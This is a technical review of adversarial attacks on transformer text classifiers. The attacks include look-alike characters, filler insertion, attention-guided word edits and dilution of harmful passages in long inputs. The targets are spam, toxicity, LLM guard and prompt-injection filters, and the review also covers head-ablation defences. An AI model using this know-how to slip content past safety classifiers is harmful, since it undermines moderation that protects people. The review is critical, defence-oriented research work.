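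They scored how concentrated each head's attention was on the original, re-split and misspelled versions of the text, then subtracted the higher of the first two scores from the third. The largest drops in concentration were about ten times as large as the largest rises, so they conclude that the heads that react most to typing errors do so by spreading their attention more widely over the context.

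However, the study's subtraction makes it easier to find that attention spreads out than that it concentrates. A rise in concentration has to exceed the scores for both the original and re-split text, but a drop only has to fall below the higher one. For example, if a head scores 0.5 on the original text and 0.4 on both the re-split and misspelled versions, the difference is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This counts as a reaction to the error even though splitting alone had the same effect. The study is good evidence that attention spreads out when an error splits a word, but weaker evidence that the wrong letter is responsible.

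Edits that don't change the spelling can also move attention. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) found that changing only the case of letters shifted attention in every text-only model tested, and that accuracy fell when the capitals drew attention to the wrong place.

Chan and colleagues studied which attention heads respond to six kinds of edit: character changes, typing errors, replaced words, synonyms, replaced tokens and shuffled tokens. They used Wikipedia text and tested four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, but analysed individual heads only in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144. They related each head's change in entropy at a 30% edit rate to its usual function, so their analysis does not show which kind of edit spreads attention most on average.

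They scored the heads for four such functions. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Copying heads make the model more likely to output the tokens they attend to.

The researchers used activation patching to find which attention heads mattered for the output. They ran the model on the altered text, replaced one head's output with its output on the original text, and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour returned. They did this only for token replacement and shuffling, which leave the length of the text unchanged.

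Patching heads with higher copying scores tended to restore more. With replaced tokens, the rank correlation between copying score and recovery across the 144 heads was 0.76 when recovery was measured by how well the model predicted the text, and 0.77 when measured by how closely its output matched the original. With shuffled tokens, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.57. But copying scores were only weakly related to changes in entropy, or how spread out a head's attention was, so ranking heads by those changes could miss the ones that mattered most for recovery.

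Patching changes a head's output directly, so it shows that the output affects the result. But the link to copying is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change how much any head copies. Copying heads may share some other property that makes them useful to patch. Chan and colleagues controlled for a head's layer and the size of the matrices that produce its output. Correlations of 0.44 to 0.78 remained, but other properties could still explain them. The error ranges reflect differences between heads, not between texts, so the pattern might differ on other writing. Neither of the patched edits splits a word, so the results don't show which heads handle a look-alike character.

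### From question answering to filters

The basic mechanism should carry over to a spam or toxicity filter built on a transformer. Look-alikes split words into fragments before the first layer in any model whose tokenizer does not clean them up. Every attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so a filter should also depend on the combination of attention and content. BERT may have an advantage in rebuilding broken words, since each fragment can attend to the fragments after it as well as those before.

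The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to BERT-type filters. The question-answering models process text from left to right and generate an answer, while a BERT-type filter classifies text using the summary token. Fine-tuning can also teach a filter to treat odd fragments as a sign of spam, in which case extra attention to them would help the filter.

The benchmark results are consistent with the earlier point that altered words do the most harm when the rest of the message offers little evidence, as in a two-word insult. Zhu and colleagues altered words at random, but someone trying to evade a filter targets the decisive ones. The maths problems with an irrelevant sentence show how much that choice can matter.

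The results for filler are the least likely to carry over to text classifiers. Words such as "um" leave every number in a maths problem intact and don't suggest a different answer. They also made up only a small part of the text, while a spammer can add more words than the original message contained. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that, even in question answering, accuracy fell as the inserted text became more similar to the question.

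In a filter, by contrast, almost any word can count as evidence. In the simplified transformer from the section on inserted words, the log-odds of spam are the weighted average of the words' values minus 1. Suppose inserted words receive only 2.5% of the attention, the upper limit for filler in Zhu and colleagues' tests. As before, neutral words have a value of 0 and ham-like words −6.

| Inserted words | Clear spam | Borderline spam |
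|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 (99%) | +0.15 (54%) |
| Neutral | +4.4 (99%) | +0.12 (53%) |
| Ham-like | +4.2 (99%) | −0.03 (49%) |

When inserted words receive a small share of the attention, the clear spam is still classified as spam, but the same share flips the borderline message if the words are ham-like. To get the clear spam through, ham-like words would need about 39% of the attention and neutral words about 82%. Inserted words can therefore be harmful even when the diversion ratio is low.

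*Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers that screen prompts for language models. It found that attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, changed differently depending on how the same text was lengthened.

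## Whether attention shows which words decide the verdict

A sender who can alter only a few words does best to alter the ones that decide the verdict. If attention marks those words, altering the most-attended words should change the verdict more often than altering the same number of others. But attention may not mark them, because a word's effect on the score depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose a filter scores "claim free tickets today" by averaging one value per word, weighted by attention, and blocks any message that scores above 2.

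| Word | Attention | Value | Contribution to the score | Score if the value drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| free | 0.30 | +8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| tickets | 0.40 | +4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| today | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The intact message scores 4.0. If an edit removes the value of "tickets", the most-attended word, the score drops to 2.4 and the filter still blocks the message. The same edit to "free" lets the message through. Attention would pick out the word that decides the verdict only if the model had learned to give its largest weights to the words with the largest values, and only experiments can show whether real classifiers do this.

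### Three ways to rank the words in spam

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three ways to choose which words to alter. The replace-one score applies DeepWordBug's unknown-token test to an LSTM filter. The spam weight is a simpler measure, the probability of spam that the LSTM gives a word on its own. The attention weight comes from an attention layer, apparently the one in their LSTM with attention, since the other two rankings also come from a recurrent network.

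They trained six filters on each of three mail collections (Enron, SpamAssassin and TREC 2007). On Enron, they altered 3% of the words. Their most damaging edit replaced the chosen words with the unknown token, the same token that a word-level vocabulary assigns to a word containing a look-alike character. The table shows the share of Enron spam that each filter then missed. The shares are calculated from the paper's error counts, with "false positives" taken to mean spam that got through, as in the paper's discussion of the results.

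| Filter | No attack | Words chosen by spam weight | By replace-one score | By attention weight | One ham sentence added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 92.6% | 36.2% | 26.9% | 2.8% |
| Fully connected network | 1.1% | 39.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional network | 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 1.0% | 49.0% | 18.7% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 2.5% | 27.7% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
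| DistilBERT | 5.0% | 91.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 16.0% |

Ranking words by spam weight got more spam past every filter than ranking them by attention did. Attention clearly beat the replace-one score only on DistilBERT. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, neither attention nor the replace-one score got more spam through. Both made the filters block more legitimate mail instead, and the share that the fully connected network blocked rose from 2% to 30% with attention and to 48% with the replace-one score. For attention, one likely reason is that its weights have no sign. A word can get a large weight because it is evidence that the message is legitimate, and destroying that word makes the message look more like spam.

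Attention does no better when measured by overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of error. In 24 tests of word-level edits on Enron (four kinds of edit on six filters), attention lowered accuracy the most of the three rankings only twice, by less than 0.3 points each time. Both cases were on the transformer trained from scratch, one with synonyms and one with antonyms. Attention lowered accuracy more than the replace-one score did in eight of the 24 tests, never by as much as one point, and was up to 10 points behind in the others. Its advantage is speed. Ranking words by attention took less than a minute, while the replace-one score took hours because it needs a query for every word.

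The study has no control in which the same number of random words were altered, so it can't show that attention picks out deciding words better than chance. The results for the LSTM with attention are not encouraging either. If its weights marked the words that decided its own verdicts, it should have lost more accuracy than the other models when those words were altered. It lost 7 points, about the same as the transformer and DistilBERT, while the plain LSTM lost 12 and the fully connected network 14. Attacks based on the spam weight, which came from the plain LSTM, did reduce that filter's accuracy the most.

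Hotoğlu and colleagues report that ranking words by spam weight also did the most damage to every filter on SpamAssassin, while the other two rankings lowered the accuracy of only some. On the much larger TREC collection, they altered 0.3% of the words and saw a similar but weaker pattern. They concede that it is hard to verify whether an altered e-mail is still spam, so these figures may overstate what a sender could achieve with readable messages.

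Adding a ham sentence let through less spam than altering words chosen by spam weight. Compared with altering the most-attended words, it let through more spam on the fully connected and convolutional networks, about the same on DistilBERT, and less on the other three. The convolutional network's figure comes from the test that added sentences to both spam and ham, because the paper's row for ham sentences alone appears to be misplaced. If the ham sentences worked by dilution, the increase in missed spam should have been larger for the transformer, which averages its vectors, than for the convolutional network, which keeps maximum values. The increase was 2.6 points for the transformer and 2.0 for the convolutional network, a difference too small to support that explanation.

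### Text messages with their most-attended words altered

Chiuseni and colleagues tested this more directly, using transformers and each model's own attention weights. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual relatives of BERT, on a mix of 27,037 English and Swahili text messages, 356 of them malicious. In preliminary experiments, edits that did not target particular words lowered both models' F1 by less than 3%. They then ranked the tokens by mean attention in the last layer and altered only the top 3, 6 or 10 by disguising characters, adding or removing spaces, or translating words between the two languages.

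| F1 lost (mBERT / XLM-RoBERTa) | Top 3 tokens | Top 6 tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters disguised | 4.8% / 0.7% | 5.4% / 4.1% | 15.2% / 23.3% |
| Spaces added or removed | 5.0% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 9.6% | 32.2% / 35.1% |
| Words translated | 1.8% / 1.6% | 2.0% / 4.0% | 2.7% / 4.8% |

The jump in F1 loss from under 3% to 35% looks like strong evidence that attention finds the deciding words, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. If false alarms stayed constant, the 35% loss means that XLM-RoBERTa caught about 32 of the roughly 71 malicious messages in the test set instead of about 66. Many of the smaller differences in the table amount to only a few messages, because missing one more lowers F1 by about 0.8%.

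The bigger problem is that the methods do not include a control that alters 3, 6 or 10 random tokens in the same way, which Chiuseni and colleagues list as future work. A single text message holds at most 160 characters, so ten tokens can be a quarter of it or more. Altering that much might do serious damage whichever tokens are altered.

The table is also evidence against the idea that a few highly attended tokens decide the verdict. If they did, altering the top three should cause much of the loss, but it never lowered performance by more than 5%. Most of the loss came between the sixth and tenth tokens when the edits disguised characters, and from the fourth onwards when they changed spaces. Translating even the top ten lowered performance by less than 5%, probably because multilingual models represent a word and its translation similarly.

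XLM-RoBERTa had the higher F1 on unaltered messages (0.957 against 0.943) but lost more than mBERT when the top ten tokens had disguised characters. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that its attention is more concentrated, which would leave its decisive tokens more exposed. They did not measure concentration, which they could have done with attention entropy. Their results with fewer altered tokens count against this explanation. A model that relies on a few tokens should lose the most when its top three are altered, yet XLM-RoBERTa lost less than 1% when those tokens had disguised characters or changed spaces, while mBERT lost about 5%. The two models also have different tokenizers, which could explain part of the gap.

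### Different weights, same verdict

These two studies use attention to judge which words matter, and researchers have argued since 2019 over whether that is justified. Jain and Wallace began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains a verdict, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the verdict. Most of their tests used an LSTM that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer, much like one of the six spam filters above.

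They ranked each text's words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how the output changes. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. On the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. At a τ of 0.4, two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out was similarly weak, but gradients and leave-one-out mostly agreed more closely with each other.

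The weak agreement between attention and gradients seems to come from the LSTM beneath the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same tasks. An LSTM mixes information between positions before the attention layer. A transformer's earlier layers do the same before its last layer, from which Chiuseni and colleagues took their weights.

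Next, the researchers kept the model's vectors fixed and changed only the attention. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, then used an optimisation program to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model gave much of its attention to "waste", but the program found weights that favoured "was" and produced practically the same output.

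The example at the start of this section shows why this is possible. Attention weights of 0.25, 0.50, 0 and 0.25 for the four words also give a score of 4.0, although the weight on "tickets" drops from the largest of the four to zero. A researcher therefore can't work out from the score alone which set of weights the model used. The second set of weights doesn't, however, show that "tickets" is unimportant under the original weights.

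One exception in these experiments may be closer to spam filtering than the film reviews are. The task was to identify diabetic patients from hospital notes, where a few words are near-certain signs of the disease. When the model labelled a patient as diabetic, changing the attention changed the output. Much spam also contains a few telltale words, so attention could be a better guide to a "spam" verdict than these experiments suggest on average. It may be a weaker guide to a "ham" verdict, which often rests on the absence of such words.

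### Removing the most-attended item

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with other measures. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead tested whether removing the most-attended item changes the verdict more than removing another one. They used models that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the verdict changed. They then did the same with a random item as a control, which the two evasion studies did not do.

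In models that attend to whole sentences, 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed verdict when the sentence with the most attention was removed but not when a random sentence was. The reverse was much rarer, so attention picks out influential sentences better than chance does. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the verdict, even though most of these texts had no more than about ten sentences.

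Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the verdict changed. Removing items in order of attention usually changed the verdict sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in order of gradient changed it sooner still. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

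These results suggest that, in the text-message study, altering the most-attended tokens would probably do more damage than altering random ones, and that choosing tokens by some other ranking would probably do more still. The gap between attention and the spam weight in the e-mail study fits that pattern. But the designs differ. Serrano and Smith removed a vector after the network had mixed in its context, so other positions still held information about the removed word. A look-alike character damages the word before any mixing, which also changes the vectors of its neighbours.

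### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights handled each text separately and ignored the part of the model that computes attention. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the program could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, the model's prediction. With that much freedom, the search could be expected to succeed, but a trained model might never produce the weights it found. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

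"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention can explain a model's decisions. The simplest sets all the attention weights to the same value and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well, the learned weights contribute too little to explain its decisions. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a task of telling world news from business news, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. Hotoğlu and colleagues did not run this test, but their LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy on Enron without an attention layer and 99.1% with one. Attention may have contributed little to that filter, which would help explain why its weights were a poor guide to the words that decided the verdict.

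Another test trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied. On one set of short film reviews, the weights hardly changed. On the diabetes task, they varied a good deal for patients without the disease, so alternative weights for those patients are weaker evidence against attention. Neither evasion study repeated its training this way, and a ranking that changes from one run to the next could not reliably identify the deciding words.

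The third test was the most favourable to attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained LSTM and used them in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They compared these weights with equal weights and with weights the simpler network learned itself. The last row of the table comes from a fourth test, in which they trained a complete model to give the same outputs as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

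| Source of the weights (F1 of the simple network) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own on all four tasks, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful. The weights of the deliberately different model helped much less, except on the anaemia task, where they had stayed closer to the original. But that model matched the original's F1 on all four tasks with clearly different attention, so the original weights are not the only ones that could lead to these verdicts. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether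 attention explains a verdict depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its verdict.

Choosing words to alter requires a nearly faithful explanation, but partial information can still help. Attention can highlight words that are often useful for the task, such as "prize" or "claim", without showing which of them decided the verdict on a particular message. That would be enough to make attention-guided edits more damaging than random ones, and would also explain why a plain list of spam-like words worked better in the e-mail study.

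### Later evidence

The dispute remains unsettled. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it plays a causal role in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the 2019 papers and finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, since both rely mainly on experiments.

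How well attention identifies informative positions also depends on the type of attention. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) measured how much information the vector at each position carries about the model's output (mutual information). They grouped the vectors by attention rank, with the most-attended vector from each text in one group, and checked whether higher-ranked groups were more informative. The average τ between attention rank and informativeness was 0.80 for additive attention, an older design that scores each position with a small network, and 0.45 for the dot-product attention used in transformers. The ranking was also unreliable when the weights were close together.

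The 2019 results may not apply to BERT-type filters, because the main experiments on both sides used additive attention, though Jain and Wallace found broadly similar results with the dot-product version. Wen and colleagues tested only single attention layers, and their measure links the output to the vectors, not to the original words.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes the explanation of a classifier's verdict but not the verdict itself. It replaces words with synonyms, choosing the versions that change the importance scores most while the classifier still puts the text in the same class. The attack worked on attention weights in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, though less well than on those in an LSTM. Attention can therefore shift a lot without any change in the verdict.

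They also ran the attack on each of BERT's 144 heads separately, replacing up to 20% of the words. Attention changed more in the later layers than in the earlier ones, while heads within a layer were about equally stable. Chiuseni and colleagues ranked tokens by the last layer, which these results suggest is among the least stable. Altering one word may change the ranking of the rest, so a list of the most-attended words in the original message could be out of date after the sender's first edit.

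## Attention heads that carry the error

An attention weight shows how much a head draws from each word, but not how the head's output affects the classification. Head ablation tests that effect directly. A researcher sets one head's output to zero, runs the same texts through the model again and records how the classifications change. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little to its performance.

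Researchers often rank heads by how much the loss changes when each head is turned off. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose a filter gives an altered spam message a 30% chance of being spam, which is a loss of 1.20. If turning off one head raises that probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51, so the head was moving the prediction away from spam. If the loss rises instead, the head was contributing to the correct classification.

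Setting a head's output to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so part of the resulting change may come from the unusual input. For this reason García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace a head's output with its output on a different text. Programming errors can also make the test unreliable. A transformer layer joins the outputs of its heads and then mixes them with a matrix, so zeroing a slice after the mixing removes a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing program. On a word-copying task with a small GPT-2, the program's scores for the 144 heads were almost unrelated to the correct ones (a correlation of 0.06), and the two lists of the five most important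 heads had no head in common.

### One dominant head or several weak ones

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used head ablation to look for the heads responsible for successful attacks on toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, which contains statements GPT-3 generated about minority groups. They altered 7,400 texts per model with a white-box attack, which uses gradients to find damaging word substitutions, and kept the altered texts that the model got wrong. They zeroed each head in turn on these texts and ranked the heads by how much the loss fell. They then switched off the top-ranked heads permanently, without retraining.

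| | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts, half of them toxic | 78.4% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Altered texts that fooled the model | 5,026 | 2,415 | 5,116 | 4,496 |
| Accuracy on those texts | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Points recovered with one head off | 50.5 | 70.4 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Points recovered with five heads off | 84.9 | 76.7 | 34.1 | 38.9 |

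Accuracy on the altered texts starts near zero because the test set contains only texts that fooled the model. Any disturbance that changes some verdicts will therefore raise accuracy and look like a recovery.

On Jigsaw, one head accounts for most of the recovery, especially in RoBERTa, where four more heads add only 6 points. The same head also matters most on unaltered Jigsaw texts, where switching it off lowers accuracy on the balanced test by 5.0 points in BERT and 11.6 in RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, switching off any one head lowers accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.6 points, and the recovery on altered texts is smaller and involves more heads.

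For both BERT and RoBERTa, the same head ranks first on altered texts from both datasets. It is head 5 of layer 9 in BERT and head 1 of layer 6 in RoBERTa, counting from zero. Since each pair of models started from the same pretrained weights, these heads probably acquired their role before fine-tuning. The ranking also did not depend on the particular texts. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the top head on a random half of the altered texts and tested it on the other half, recovery stayed within one point.

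The edits differ from the look-alike characters and benign insertions that concern a spam filter. They replace words with other words that the tokenizer knows, so they don't fragment words or add text. They may also change the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, partly with human judges, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning. Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't describe checking whether their edits preserve meaning. In one of their examples, the attack turns "USA" into "us" in a mild complaint about the immigration system, and the classifier then labels the complaint toxic.

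### Most of the repaired texts were false alarms

In that example, the model labelled a harmless comment toxic, which is the opposite of an evasion. Most of the errors on Jigsaw are of this kind. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic to begin with, so at least 4,443 of the 5,026 altered texts that fooled BERT (88%) must have been harmless comments that it labelled toxic. For RoBERTa, it was at least 1,832 of 2,415 (76%). A model can correct all of these errors by labelling more texts harmless, even if it gets no better at telling harmless texts from toxic ones.

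Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off two heads and measured recovery on test sets with different shares of toxic texts, so recovery can be estimated separately for toxic and harmless texts. If a set is 10% toxic, its overall recovery is 0.1 times the recovery on toxic texts plus 0.9 times the recovery on harmless ones. RoBERTa's recovery on Jigsaw was 87.06 points at 10% toxic and 9.90 at 90%. Only recoveries of about 0.3 points on toxic texts and 96.7 on harmless ones produce both figures. The table applies this calculation to all four models. The estimates match the paper's results at 30%, 50% and 70% toxic to within about half a point.

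| Change in accuracy with two heads off (points) | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered toxic texts | 0 | 0 | +13 | +40 |
| Altered harmless texts | +74 | +97 | +34 | +26 |
| Unaltered toxic texts | −21 | −41 | −2 | +1 |
| Unaltered harmless texts | +1 | +3 | +1 | −3 |

On Jigsaw, switching off the heads helped the model catch almost none of the toxic comments that had evaded it. The whole recovery came from harmless comments that had been wrongly flagged, and the model missed far more unaltered toxic comments than before, so its predictions shifted towards "harmless". Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe these heads as selective detectors of toxic text. Switching them off would naturally remove false alarms, but it is hard to see how it could catch more abuse.

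The shift also explains why the paper reports two very different accuracy losses on unaltered texts for the same RoBERTa head, 0.6 points or less in the abstract and 11.58 in the test of individual heads. The 11.58-point loss comes from turning off one head on a test set that is half toxic. The abstract's figure comes from turning off two heads on Jigsaw's natural mix, which is 7.9% toxic, where accuracy fell from 94.45% to 93.89%. Of 1,000 comments in that mix, 79 are toxic. By the estimates above, the altered model misses about 33 more of them and raises about 25 fewer false alarms, for a net loss of about 0.8 points, close to the reported 0.56.

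Accuracy hides the damage because toxic comments are rare. A filter that never blocked anything would be right 92.1% of the time on the natural mix. RoBERTa's accuracies on the two test sets imply that it caught roughly 63% of toxic comments with all its heads on and would catch roughly 21% with two heads off, even though accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. The abstract's limit on lost accuracy also fails on ToxiGen, where switching off two heads lowered accuracy by 1.0 point in BERT and 0.7 in RoBERTa.

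RoBERTa on ToxiGen is the most promising case. Switching off two heads recovered 40% of the altered toxic texts and 26% of the altered harmless ones, and it changed accuracy on unaltered texts by 3 points or less in either class. A shift towards one class can't explain recovery in both. But texts that have only just crossed the classification threshold can cross back after almost any disturbance, so switching off other heads might have recovered some of them too. Huang checks for this by drawing random sets of heads, some from the same layers as the chosen ones, and comparing the effects. In Huang's test, zeroing the five selected heads did far more damage than zeroing any of 1,000 random sets. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed each head, but they don't report how many altered texts zeroing a typical head recovers.

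### Comparison with retraining

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared switching off two heads with two kinds of retraining. One, FGM, trains the model on embeddings nudged in the direction that raises the loss most. The other adds altered texts to the training data, one for every three unaltered texts.

| Accuracy on altered texts | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
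|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads off | 66.0% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Retrained on nudged embeddings | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Retrained on altered texts | 65.8% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

They conclude that switching off heads suits a classifier with one dominant head, and that retraining suits one whose work is spread over many. The mix of errors may explain the Jigsaw results more simply. If most of the altered texts are harmless comments, any method that makes the model call more texts harmless will score well, and switching off a head that detects toxicity does that. The ToxiGen columns give a fairer comparison. Retraining on altered texts scored best in both, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. On Jigsaw, retraining lowered that accuracy by 6.1 points in BERT and 10.9 in RoBERTa. The figures for nudged embeddings come from the best round of training, which makes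 that method look better than it is on Jigsaw, where BERT's score fell from 42.7% to 10.9% in the next round.

The researchers tested the model with attention heads turned off on texts they had altered to fool the original model. A sender with the same access could rerun the attack on the modified model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this as a common pattern, in which stronger attacks soon broke defences tested only against fixed ones.

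### Differences between demographic groups

Recovery also varied with the group a text was about. With two heads turned off, BERT recovered 67.1 points on altered Jigsaw comments about any group, but 49.7 on those about Black people and 57.5 on those about white people. It recovered 90.0 points on comments about Hindus and 100 on those about people with intellectual or learning disabilities, though each of these groups had fewer than 30 altered comments. On ToxiGen, recovery ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans.

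Furniturewala and Zubiaga see this as evidence that individual heads encode biases against particular groups. Differences in the share of each group's comments that are toxic could produce the same gaps. BERT recovered about 74% of altered harmless Jigsaw comments and none of the toxic ones. If a tenth of one group's altered comments were toxic and a third of another's, the recoveries would be about 67 and 49 points, even if every head treated the two groups identically. A low recovery would then mean that the group was the target of more real abuse in the test set.

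To separate the two explanations, a study has to keep the sentence the same and change only the group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) did this with four language models and 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The differences in false alarms largely disappeared, because they had come from reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some of the groups. Nobody has yet done the same with altered texts and ablated heads.

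### Larger models and other classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the ablation on Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads that screens messages for language models. The gradient attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, or 80.5%. The model's accuracy on unaltered ToxiGen texts was 69.2%, so the 1,609 must include many that it misclassified before the edit.

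Switching off one head in layer 1 raised accuracy on the altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off five raised it only to 43.5%, although each of the other four raised it by 20 to 33 points when switched off alone. Switching off different heads therefore seems to correct largely the same texts, possibly the ones closest to the threshold. Most of these heads lie in layers 0 and 1, while the heads that matter most on unaltered texts lie in layers 7 to 14. This is encouraging for a defence because it suggests that one could remove the weakness without harming detection on unaltered texts. But the abstract's claim of a loss of 0.6 points or less is unsupported for Llama Guard 2, because the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that they did not measure the loss for that model.

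Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, studied a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions aimed at a language model. They used 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. When they switched off the six heads that contributed most to catching attacks, the classifier caught 257 fewer attacks and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts, a milder version of the Jigsaw trade-off. F1 fell by only 0.014, so other heads must compensate for most of the loss. They also found that the same head could push towards "attack" on one prompt and "harmless" on another, which makes it hard to call a head vulnerable in general.

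### Strengthening heads against inserted text

The closest evidence on benign insertion comes from strengthening attention heads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages inside neutral Wikipedia text. Across 15 guard models, the average share of harmful texts caught fell by about 50 percentage points as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The drop was only about 18 points when copies of the harmful passage filled the space instead, so most of the loss came from the neutral filler rather than length alone. In six models that they examined more closely, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

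They then picked the 5% of heads in each model that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler, and multiplied those heads' attention to that passage by up to 8. Detection on long texts rose by 6.4 points from 47.8%, while the same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered detection. Showing the models only the harmful passage raised detection by 22.5 points. Attention in these heads therefore accounts for part of the detection loss caused by dilution, but increasing it recovered less than a third of what removing the filler did.

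The test contained only harmful texts, so it can't show whether the boost would also cause false alarms. The boost also requires knowing where the harmful passage is. A practical version, which sharpens the selected heads' attention wherever it already points, raised the average F1 on the main benchmark from 64.9% to 76.4%. That score penalises false alarms, but about 58% of the benchmark's texts are harmful, and a model that labelled everything harmful would score about 73%. As with the Jigsaw results, separate figures for the two classes would show how much of the gain comes from telling harmful and harmless texts apart more accurately.

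### When the heads are right and the verdict is wrong

Zeroing attention heads can't locate an error that arises in another part of the model. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) also examined the feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each position after attention. The classifier in the study, Foundation-Sec, labels scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language, as malicious or benign. It is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on cybersecurity text, so Fetterman could run every test on the original Llama too.

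Fetterman matched 293 malicious scripts with benign ones that contained the same suspicious command, so that the command alone could not decide the label, and kept only pairs that the classifier got right. In one test, copying the outputs of four heads in layer 12 (of 32) from one script in a pair into the other removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed the verdict in 87 pairs. The paper describes copying from the malicious script into the benign one, to test whether the heads are enough to create a malicious verdict. But the figures are losses of malicious evidence, which fits copying from the benign script into the malicious one and shows that the verdict depends on the heads.

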